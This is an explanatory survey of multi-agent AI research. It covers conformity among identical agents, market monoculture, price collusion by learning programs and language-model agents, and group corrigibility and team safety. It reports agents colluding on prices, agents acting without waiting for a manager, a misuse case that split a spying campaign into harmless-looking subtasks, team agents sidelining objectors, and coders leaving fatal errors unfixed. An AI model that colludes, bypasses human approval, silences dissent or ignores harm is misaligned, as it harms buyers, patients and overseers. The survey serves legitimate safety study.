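The results for mixed groups are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the all-agent comparisons. The researchers filled the groups that needed more people first, so the number of agents in a group was linked to when its human members arrived. Some groups also shared recruitment periods, which leaves few independent comparisons. The all-human groups played earlier in the month, and the agents had no money at stake. Still, the figures of 80 and 44 minutes follow almost directly from the agents all taking the same road, so they depend little on which people took part.

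### Identical names and a flooded queue

Anthropic saw the same conformity in less structured tasks. When 30 agents running on one model started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that set no subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

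Similar agents can also exhaust a shared resource by making the same choice. In another test, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Similarity only partly explains the flooded queue. Asking more often helps whichever agent does it, so a varied group of selfish agents might also have raced to ask more. Identical agents are likely to start racing at the same time, with none holding back. Anthropic didn't run the same test with people, so it is hard to say how much worse the agents were than people would have been.

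Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but warns that its success depends on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model cooperates. Agents that can communicate don't always make different choices. When a group of them had to create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Those working on similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to differ more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

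### Shared models or shared selling rules?

People worry about this kind of monoculture most often in finance. If millions of investors take advice from the same few models, they might all sell at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with a simulation of automated wealth management, and the results only partly support the worry.

The simulated agents are fixed-rule controllers, though Kohli set the correlation between their opinions to match measurements of real language models. They trade 20 large US shares, whose underlying price movements come from records for 1990 to 2022. An agent's opinion of each share combines a part common to all models, one specific to its provider and one specific to its client. Many agents also follow automatic risk rules. Half reduce their clients' shareholdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of more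 than 15%. All these agents check their rules daily and trade at once.

One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At that level of concentration, the opinions of simulated clients vary about as much as those of two independent investors, no matter how many clients are simulated. Spreading the clients evenly over a huge number of providers would raise this only to the equivalent of 3.5 independent investors, because different models also agree with one another.

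The main measure of danger is how far the agents push the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This drop was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market. It grew as agents managed more money, but not when more of them used the same model.

Agents' opinions mostly lead them to sell one company's shares and buy another's, which has little effect on the market as a whole. The whole market falls only when agents reduce all their holdings together, which the risk rules make them do. With identical opinions, agents that checked every day caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from an older kind of automated adviser, which reviewed its clients once a month on staggered dates.

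Kohli then changed one feature at a time, keeping the same clients, opinions and underlying price movements:

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personalised opinions | +6% |
| Large random variations in opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A circuit breaker on the agents' combined trading | −35% |
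| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, circuit breaker and varied settings together | −63% |

Using ten providers had an effect indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way. Varying the risk settings worked much better because clients no longer reached their selling points together. Each client still had a risk limit, and clients' returns did not measurably fall. Random opinions caused so much extra trading that they cost clients up to 2.3% a year.

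The best remedy depended on which selling rule the agents shared. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65% and slower trading cut them by 19%. When every agent sold after a loss, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34% and varying the settings made no clear difference. A regulator who required only "diversity" could easily pick the wrong kind.

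Using several providers did help when one of them made a mistake. Kohli gave all the agents of one provider the same false pessimism for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider had the same error, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however the agents were divided among them.

These results also show that shared opinions can lead to market-wide selling. They caused little of it in the main tests because they were mostly about which shares to prefer. When the agents shared a gloomy view of the market itself, the market fell. Real language models could form such a view from a single alarming news story.

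The simulation gives little support for Kohli's further conclusion that different models would reduce crowding into individual shares. Having ten equal providers changed the largest price movements in single shares by between +1% and −3%, well within the margin of error. More personalised advice did somewhat better, at least for the movements of shares relative to one another, which shrank by 10% to 15%.

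In replays of past crises, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash, in which these shares fell about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. The three remedies together reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points, although with a wide margin of error. The slower declines of 2008 and 2022 ended no deeper than without the agents, which had sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

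No data yet exist on agents trading at this scale, so Kohli modeled what could happen. The model leaves out investors who would notice the agents' forced selling and buy at low prices, and those who would sell ahead of it. The comparison between remedies is more believable than the size of any particular fall, because the combined remedy cut the worst falls by 59% to 70% under each of the 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried.

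### Adding people, models or randomness

In the road game's mixed groups, people helped because they noticed what the agents were doing and did the opposite. With 15 agents, people took the emptier road 91% of the time, so their own choices were almost as uniform as the agents'. Doing the opposite worked well when people made up half the group and less well when they made up a quarter.

It also took time. People had at least ten seconds for each choice and several days to learn the pattern, whereas the most frantic trading in the 2010 flash crash lasted about 15 seconds. People may also become less independent if they consult the same models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that a community of human forecasters was still much more accurate than the best language model it tested, but warned that this could change as forecasters rely more on AI. The errors of the models it compared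 had a correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, asking three of them gives the equivalent of about 1.2 independent opinions, slightly fewer than the 1.3 the paper reports.

Using different models is a more obvious way to add variety, but it only helps if the models tend to make different choices. It clearly helped in the naming game and the forecasting tests, but it might not have done much on the roads. After the warning, GPT-5.4 mini chose the emptier road 4% of the time, and Claude and Gemini each did so 13% of the time. If those rates stayed the same, an equal mixture of the three would still put about 90% of drivers on the crowded road, and the average journey would take roughly 86 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test such a mixture, and the models might have adapted to one another.

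Another approach is to use one model but give each copy different information to act on. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents sharing a limited resource. Groups used the resource better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, even though both conditions used the same numbers and prompts overall.

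But agents don't always use randomness well. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents play a game in which whoever chose the less popular side won. A single agent running on a stronger Gemini model did slightly better than the ten on a weaker one. When six agents used the stronger model, they crowded onto the same side and did worse than the other five. Giving every agent a private random number made the stronger agents less alike in two of three settings, but didn't restore their advantage. Few choices followed the number. The study was a small pilot with at most three runs of each setup.

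Telling models how to differ may work better than only rewarding them for it. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to write up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model matched 12% of the time, less than half as often as when they were only rewarded for differing. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy barely helped.

In the road experiments, the most effective change was to give agents different information, which required neither people nor a second model. In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the tip and warning and the rest yesterday's travel times. The average journey took 65 minutes when 5 agents were warned, 71 when none were, and 95 when all were. Agents that saw the travel times leaned towards the emptier road and warned agents leaned strongly away from it, so a group with roughly 70% of the former and 30% of the latter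 split nearly evenly between the roads.

The operator of a closed environment can create this variety by choosing what each agent sees, or avoid the problem by assigning the roads, as Ocado's planner reserves squares for its robots. Either is much harder in a market where thousands of owners deploy their own agents that all read the same news. Even a single operator would have to remeasure the balance after every model change. GPT-6 Luna avoided the emptier road with or without the warning, so a mix of messages tuned for GPT-5.4 mini could fail after an upgrade.

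## Price collusion in all-algorithm and mixed markets

When sellers' agents collude, their owners profit and buyers pay higher prices. Economists have run similar pricing games with people, with programs and with both together, so closed and mixed environments can be compared fairly directly. Most of the programs are learning algorithms or language-model agents, but one of the main experiments used a fixed rule.

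### A price war between two sellers

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. In each round, both sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers then buy one unit each from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is no higher than 4. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the buyers evenly.

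If both sellers charge 4, each sells 30 units and earns 120. If one cuts its price to 3 while the other stays at 4, the cheaper seller serves all 60 buyers and earns 180. If a price war brings both prices down to 1, each earns 30.

In a single round, a seller facing a rival at 4 should undercut. In a repeated game, the rival can retaliate. Suppose it responds to undercutting with one round at a price of 1 and then returns to 4. Undercutting now earns 180 followed by 30, while matching earns 120 twice. Matching brings in more overall, but undercutting pays sooner, so the choice depends on how patient the seller is. Let δ be the value today of earning 1 in the next round. Matching pays if

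120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ,

which means δ must be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.95, matching is worth 234 and undercutting 208.5. At δ = 0.5, undercutting wins by 195 to 180. A harsher threat also works on less patient sellers. If the rival would charge 0 forever after being undercut, matching pays once δ reaches 1/3.

A third seller makes collusion harder. At a shared price of 4, each of the three earns only 80, while undercutting still earns 180 and a price war at 1 earns each seller 20. Undercutting and then facing one round of retaliation earns 200 over two rounds, compared with 160 for colluding, so retaliation has to last more than one round to deter undercutting, however patient the sellers are.

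### Learning to keep prices high without a message

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that pricing programs could learn such threats by themselves using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, took a similar approach with the game above and a δ of 0.95.

Each program kept a table with an entry for every price it could charge after every combination of prices in the previous round. With two sellers, that makes 36 × 6 = 216 entries, each estimating how much profit would follow. After every round, the program adjusted one entry:

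new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round).

The learning rate α sets how much a single round changes a program's estimates, and was about 0.03 in Werner's main two-seller runs. The programs often tried random prices at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Suppose both sellers have just charged 4. If the rival never retaliated, undercutting it in every round would be worth 180/(1 − 0.95) = 3,600, compared with 2,400 for matching, so the program would learn to undercut. If the rival retaliates for one round, undercutting once is worth about 2,375, slightly less than matching. The rival has a reason to retaliate because it sells nothing if it stays at 4 while the other seller charges 3. The programs exchange no messages, and no developer has to program them to retaliate.

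Two such programs reached an average price of 3.97, almost the maximum buyers would pay. In 81% of the simulations, they learned rules that made undercutting unprofitable. With three programs, the average price was 2.26, still above the competitive price of 1, and the programs learned such rules in 63% of simulations.

This learning may be too slow for a real market. Werner counted a program as finished only after its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would take about 274 years for a shop that changed its prices daily. Firms can avoid the wait by training a program in a simulation and then using the finished rule, but the simulation has to resemble the real market. A program may also learn a rule that works only with the programs it trained with. Just over half of the best three-seller programs learned punishments lasting more than one round, and most of these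 punishments followed a pattern that appeared only once.

The setting is also artificial, with six possible prices, identical products and buyers who never refuse a price of 4 or less. Results vary between simulations too. In the tests by Bichler and colleagues, most pairs of learning algorithms ended near the competitive price. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that Q-learning programs tended to cooperate less than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other. The difference was largest when cooperation was risky or not worthwhile.

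Some evidence from real markets supports this concern. Werner cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, prices rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers couldn't see the stations' software, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to retaliate as the simulated programs did.

### Language-model sellers

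Language-model agents can begin colluding on prices within a few rounds, without thousands of rounds of learning. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate.

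Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public price board, so a ban on private messages would not have been enough to prevent the matching.

Competition also pushes sellers of identical goods towards the same price, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Judging collusion requires knowing how far the price is above cost, but Anthropic's description of the game gives no price levels and includes no human group for comparison. Anthropic's agents also didn't always cooperate when they could communicate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

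In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents charged about 22% above the competitive price. Three patient agents charged 36% above it, but took longer to reach that level. Four charged 11% above it, and five only 3%. Collusion also weakened when one agent was less patient than the other, and broke down when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program, which could not interpret its attempts to cooperate.

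Collusion can be more severe in other kinds of market. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested language models as competing sellers in markets where sellers choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. Prices rose to as much as 200% above the competitive level.

### All-human, mixed and all-algorithm markets

To compare these results with human behaviour, Werner recruited 313 people to play the same pricing game. Some played against each other and some against a program that had finished learning. In the table, 1 is the competitive price and 4 is the highest price buyers will pay. The program charged 4 if every seller had just charged 4 or every seller had just charged 1, and it charged 1 after almost anything else.

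| Sellers | Average price | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 2.48 | 10 |
| 1 person, 1 algorithm | 2.61 | 32 |
| 2 algorithms | 3.97 | 1,000 simulations |
| 3 people | 1.86 | 7 |
| 2 people, 1 algorithm | 1.32 | 7 |
| 1 person, 2 algorithms | 2.48 | 21 |
| 3 algorithms | 2.26 | 1,000 simulations |

With two sellers, the all-algorithm market was clearly worse for buyers. Replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference, but replacing both raised the price by about 60%. With three sellers, the results are less clear because people got better at colluding with practice. By their third and last game they averaged 2.40, no lower than the algorithms. Any advantage to buyers from human sellers therefore depended on how experienced the sellers were.

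In the last game with one person and one algorithm, Werner estimated that 61% of people always cooperated, 10% always charged 1, and 29% tried to exploit the algorithm. The exploiters charged 3 whenever it returned to 4, matched its retaliatory price of 1, and then repeated the cycle. This earned an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from cooperating. Against two algorithms, the same strategy earned 100, more than the 80 from cooperating.

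Normann and Sternberg (2021, *Human-Algorithm Interaction*) found that a single algorithm could raise prices in a three-seller experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn. The 309 participants chose between a high price of 100 and a low price of 60. Each seller earned 800 if all three chose the high price and 480 if all three chose the low price. If only one seller chose the low price, that seller earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing.

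In half the sessions, an algorithm with a fixed rule made one seller's decisions, and a participant who had no say in them received the profit. The algorithm started with the high price, then always chose it if both rivals had just done so, half the time if one had, and never if neither had. When participants didn't know whether an algorithm was present, sellers in the third game chose the high price 51% of the time in markets with the algorithm and 22% in all-human markets. When they did know, the figures were 38% and 28%, and the algorithm's effect was not statistically significant. These percentages include the algorithm's own choices, but the four conditions rank in the same order when only human choices are counted.

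The algorithm's owner earned less than the other two sellers, who could undercut the algorithm while it still offered the high price. No seller would therefore want to adopt it first, even though all three would benefit if one did. *Hybrid collusion* (2021), an earlier version of the study, also tested markets with four sellers and found no significant difference.

The two experiments got different results for markets with one algorithm and two human sellers, probably because the algorithms differed in how readily they returned to a high price after being undercut. The Bonn rule still charged the high price half the time when only one person was cooperating. Werner's program usually returned to a price of 4 only after all three sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and the two people then had to raise their prices to 4 together, which they rarely did. The evidence for Werner's finding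 that one algorithm lowered prices is also fairly weak, with only seven independent groups on each side of the comparison and a p-value of 0.07.

### One seller who won't play along

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, Normann and colleagues let people choose whether to use an algorithm. They gave 200 participants access to a program that colluded perfectly with copies of itself and told them it could raise profits. Half could let the program set their prices for a whole game, while the other half received recommendations they could ignore. Another 100 people had no program.

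Between 45% and 86% of people used the program, depending on the game and the condition, but use fell over time. In the first game, prices were highest where people could hand over control. By the fifth, prices were lower in both groups with access to the program than in the group without it. Some people had rejected its recommendations or undercut rivals who used it, which made it less attractive to everyone else. This is good evidence for human involvement, although the benefit came from people pursuing their own profit, not from supervising the market.

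Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, give a theoretical reason why one person can have such a large effect. In their model, *N* sellers choose prices between 0, the cost of production, and 1, the highest that buyers will pay. All begin with AI agents whose strategies support high prices. One seller, whose profit is no higher than the median, then starts setting prices by hand, using a simple method that in the long run earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned. The average market price can then be no higher than about

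(ln *N* + 1)/*N*.

With only two sellers this is 0.85, so one person may not help buyers much in a small market. With ten sellers it is 0.33, and with a hundred it is 0.06. If five sellers price by hand, the limit is about 0.09 however many agents there are. These results assume that the agents keep the strategies they had before anyone switched to pricing by hand. If they can adjust to who is pricing by hand, one person may have little effect on the price, even in a very large market. This is a serious limitation because a firm whose rival started undercutting it would probably update its agent.

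The outsider can also be an algorithm. Deshpande and Jacobson disrupted collusion by making a few dominant agents choose whatever was most profitable given their rivals' current behaviour. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging agents for the expected damages from collusion brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that priced at random reduced them most. A closed market could therefore gain some of the benefit of human competitors by including agents that behave differently, if somebody has the authority to add them.

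### Speculators who exploit trend followers

Learning algorithms can also collude when they trade in financial markets. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises two simulation studies with Dou and Ji. In the first, trading programs with information about an asset's true value learned to trade on it less aggressively. This raised their combined profits, but made trading harder for others and prices less informative. When prices contained little random noise, the programs traded less aggressively because they had learned that aggressive trading would provoke retaliation. When noise was high, they did so because a few bad results had led them to avoid aggressive strategies, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

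In the second study, the speculators could plan ahead. The simulated market also contained trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Knowledge at Wharton presented this research to a wider audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

Suppose, for example, that good news raises a share's true value from £10 to £11. The speculators buy heavily and push the price to £12. Trend followers see it rising and buy too, taking it to £13. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to £11, so anyone who bought at £13 has lost £2 a share.

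*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on a high shop price. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan, for instance by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, a speculator who failed to cooperate is difficult to punish. When trend following was strong, the programs nevertheless learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating, using rules triggered by past prices. Programs that only reacted to past results did not produce this pattern.

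Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets, because an algorithm doesn't detect whether it is in a laboratory. However, a learning algorithm's behaviour depends on the market it was trained in, and real trend followers might behave differently after losing money.

The scheme works only if someone other than the speculators buys at the inflated price, because among the speculators alone, one's trading profit would be another's loss. In a mixed market, the victims can be people who trade directly, but a closed market could also include simple trend-following programs that manage people's savings.

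### High prices in a calm market

Price collusion gives much less warning than a flash crash. In the two-seller game, the price can stay at 4 indefinitely, so a circuit breaker that reacts to sudden movements would never halt trading. The threat of price wars keeps prices high, but the wars that would reveal this threat become rare once each program has learned not to trigger them.

The sellers also have no reason to complain. Each told its agent to make as much profit as possible, and each earns 120 a round instead of 30. The 60 buyers together pay 240 instead of 60, but they are outside the group of agents and see only two shops charging the same price. To know they were overpaying, they would need to know the product's cost or its competitive price, both of which researchers know because they designed the game.

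Investigators face a similar problem. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, assuming that people find it hard to collude without talking. According to *Pricing algorithms in hybrid competition between human actors and algorithms*, a project page from the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), self-learning algorithms leave competition authorities no evidence to use. That claim is too strong for agents like Anthropic's, whose private messages would have been excellent evidence, but those agents also colluded without messages. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that authorities can't verify how human executives reason either, so they judge tacit collusion by what firms do.

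Judging whether prices are collusive requires something to compare them with. In the German petrol study, researchers could see how prices changed as stations adopted algorithms, but such comparisons will become harder if algorithms set every price in an industry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that AI agents may learn how people think while people remain unable to understand the agents, and recommends dividing financial markets so that a human market remains as a fallback. Its main concerns are prices that people cannot interpret and weaker central banks, but a separate human market might also help reveal collusion by showing what people charge for the same thing.

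## Whether individually safe agents make a safe group

A developer might try to make a closed environment safe by testing each agent alone, fixing its faults and then putting the agents together. This assumes that a group is safe if every member is. Railway engineers avoid that assumption by proving the safety of the whole line as well as each train.

AI developers still mostly test one agent at a time. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) notes that the only group tests in system cards (the reports developers publish on new models) are a simulated business contest and some basic tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Yet a group can do things that each member would refuse to do. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out.

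### Why one agent would accept an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a reason an agent might want to be corrigible. The agent in their model can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and will always allow the good action and block the bad one, waiting for their decision is worth 5 on average. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore does better by waiting.

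People make mistakes, however, and an agent that is confident enough may expect to do better without them. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out where this happens. Let the agent's estimate of the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and let *β* measure how erratically the person chooses. The agent waits as long as

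|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*.

When *σ* and *β* both equal 1, the agent waits if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts without asking if *μ* is above 0.5, and switches itself off if *μ* is below −0.5.

### How two such agents can fail together

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other agents are off. Their definition for a group uses a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off.

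In the simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once or wait for its government. The payoffs are symmetric, so the table shows only one system's.

| This system's choice | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
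| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system is individually corrigible because, when the other is off, it earns 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. When both are on, both waiting is an equilibrium that earns each of them 6. But if one acts, the other earns 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so both acting is also an equilibrium and the group is not corrigible.

The likelihood of the bad outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do. If the other acts with probability *p* and otherwise waits, acting is worth 4 − *p* and waiting is worth 6 − 4*p*. Acting is better only if *p* is above two thirds, so a mild suspicion that the other will act would not start the race.

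Rival countries are a poor model of a closed environment with one owner. In a closer example from the published paper, one firm has two agents, each in charge of an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either agent. The agents and the manager all want the firm to profit. If only one campaign runs, each agent expects its own to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both run, they split a fixed budget 40/60.

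When the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. When both are on, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. The agents share a goal but disagree about the facts, so each expects the other campaign to lose money and launches first because the manager could otherwise run only that one. They expect −0.10 and 0.10 from this outcome, but would have expected 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

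Agrawal and colleagues also proved that if doing both agents' actions is worth exactly the sum of doing each alone, the group is corrigible if and only if every member is. In that case, one agent's action adds the same amount to the value of each of the other's options, so it doesn't change how those options compare.

Without that condition, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose doing both actions adds 0.15 to the sum of their values. An agent that values its own action at 0.4 would wait if alone, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55, and it acts without asking. The general theorem is that, for some ways of combining values and some beliefs, every agent is individually corrigible but both waiting is not the only equilibrium.

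A theorem like this can show that safety isn't guaranteed, but not how often groups fail. Its idealised agents choose simultaneously, cannot talk and never update their beliefs. The margins in the advertising example are also small, and the failure there depends on a manager who makes mistakes. If the manager always picked the best option, neither agent could gain by acting without asking. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier studied games in which agents can always ask for supervision, and worked out what an agent facing an adversary must believe in order to ask. Corrigible groups are therefore possible, but someone has to check that the group itself meets the conditions.

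### Teams that caught fewer sepsis cases

Experiments with language-model agents have also found that a group's safety can differ from that of its members. People at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme worked on all the experiments described here, and most of the models tested are Claude models.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that US regulators had punished, such as discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals served the business goals better but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a seven-point scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came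 from teams also rated the teams' work as less ethical.

Some team members objected, but the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the final proposal was less likely to reflect the objectors' concerns. An agent working alone can stop a job by refusing it, but in a team the other agents may do the work instead.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

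The agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money, because catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of $1,445 even with no false alarms. In the team version, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another.

In a second task, agents recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more readers. The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored than a single agent running on the same model. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

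| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis gap means that the teams' programs missed an average of 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so a developer who tested its teams only on news would have concluded that they were nearly as safe as a single agent.

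Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished in the consulting jobs and in their version of the sepsis task, but stayed the same in news. Srinivasan and colleagues found large gaps on the sepsis task with the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although their teams were organised differently.

Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. This is weak evidence that those models work more safely in teams, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the teamwork instructions.

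### Nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem for someone else. Coders who had written one part of the program often never ran the finished version on patient data. Coders who did see the program miss patients were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. Some argued that the failures were acceptable or that another agent should deal with them.

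To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the original difference. On the news task, they accounted for just 16% of the difference between single agents and teams, a share not clearly different from zero.

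The 84% is an association because the researchers could not assign which agents would notice a problem. They did assign the team structures at random, so the overall effect of working in a team is causal.

The coders' behaviour is also partly what developers want. An agent that rewrote its colleagues' files whenever it disagreed with them would be dangerous in another way. Staying within an assigned task works well if someone is assigned to check the work as a whole, but no one in these teams was.

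### A safety lead works better than more reviewers

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, but none reliably closed the gap. They had coders review each other's work, gave each coder a dedicated reviewer, and had the manager approve everything. They also told reviewers to focus on safety and told each coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped the two most capable models on the sepsis task, but not enough to be dependable.

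Having the manager appoint a safety lead worked better. This coder was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The researchers combined this with a document in which the manager set out what safety required before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
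|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 |
| Single agent | 24 |

On the news task, the lead and document together brought teams within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. In the consulting jobs, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command similarly helped Opus 4.1.

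A higher safety score isn't always better. A program that treated all 100 patients would catch every case, but at $4,000 per patient. The safety document seems to have pushed the programs partly in this direction, because it made them more cautious without making the agents test them more. The researchers therefore aimed to match what a single agent would choose rather than maximize the safety score.

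Assigning roles does not always help. In Anthropic's game-building test, it made little difference whether agents had set roles, took orders from a "CEO" or organised themselves. The games were hard to play in every case, perhaps because the models had poor taste in games, which reorganising them wouldn't fix. The safety lead had a much narrower job and could check the result by running the program.

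### One agent for everyone, or one each

The sepsis coders all had to balance the same instructions, but in many real settings each agent would have a different user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement.

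In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers had to merge bug fixes before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic had to rebook a routine patient to fit in an urgent one. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with agents in teams able to message one another. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value, and the third shows how often both patients got appointments.

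| Environment | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a request, such as eating early because of medication. Across the models tested in this environment, the single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

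Many agents did nothing in the budget task, which was part of the problem. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Teams also prioritized poorly when merging code, putting the more valuable fix first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the single agent.

In clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases that the team missed. The agents tended to offer a later appointment instead of moving another patient's. Messaging didn't necessarily help. Opus 5 teams whose agents shared patient notes but couldn't message one another succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could do both.

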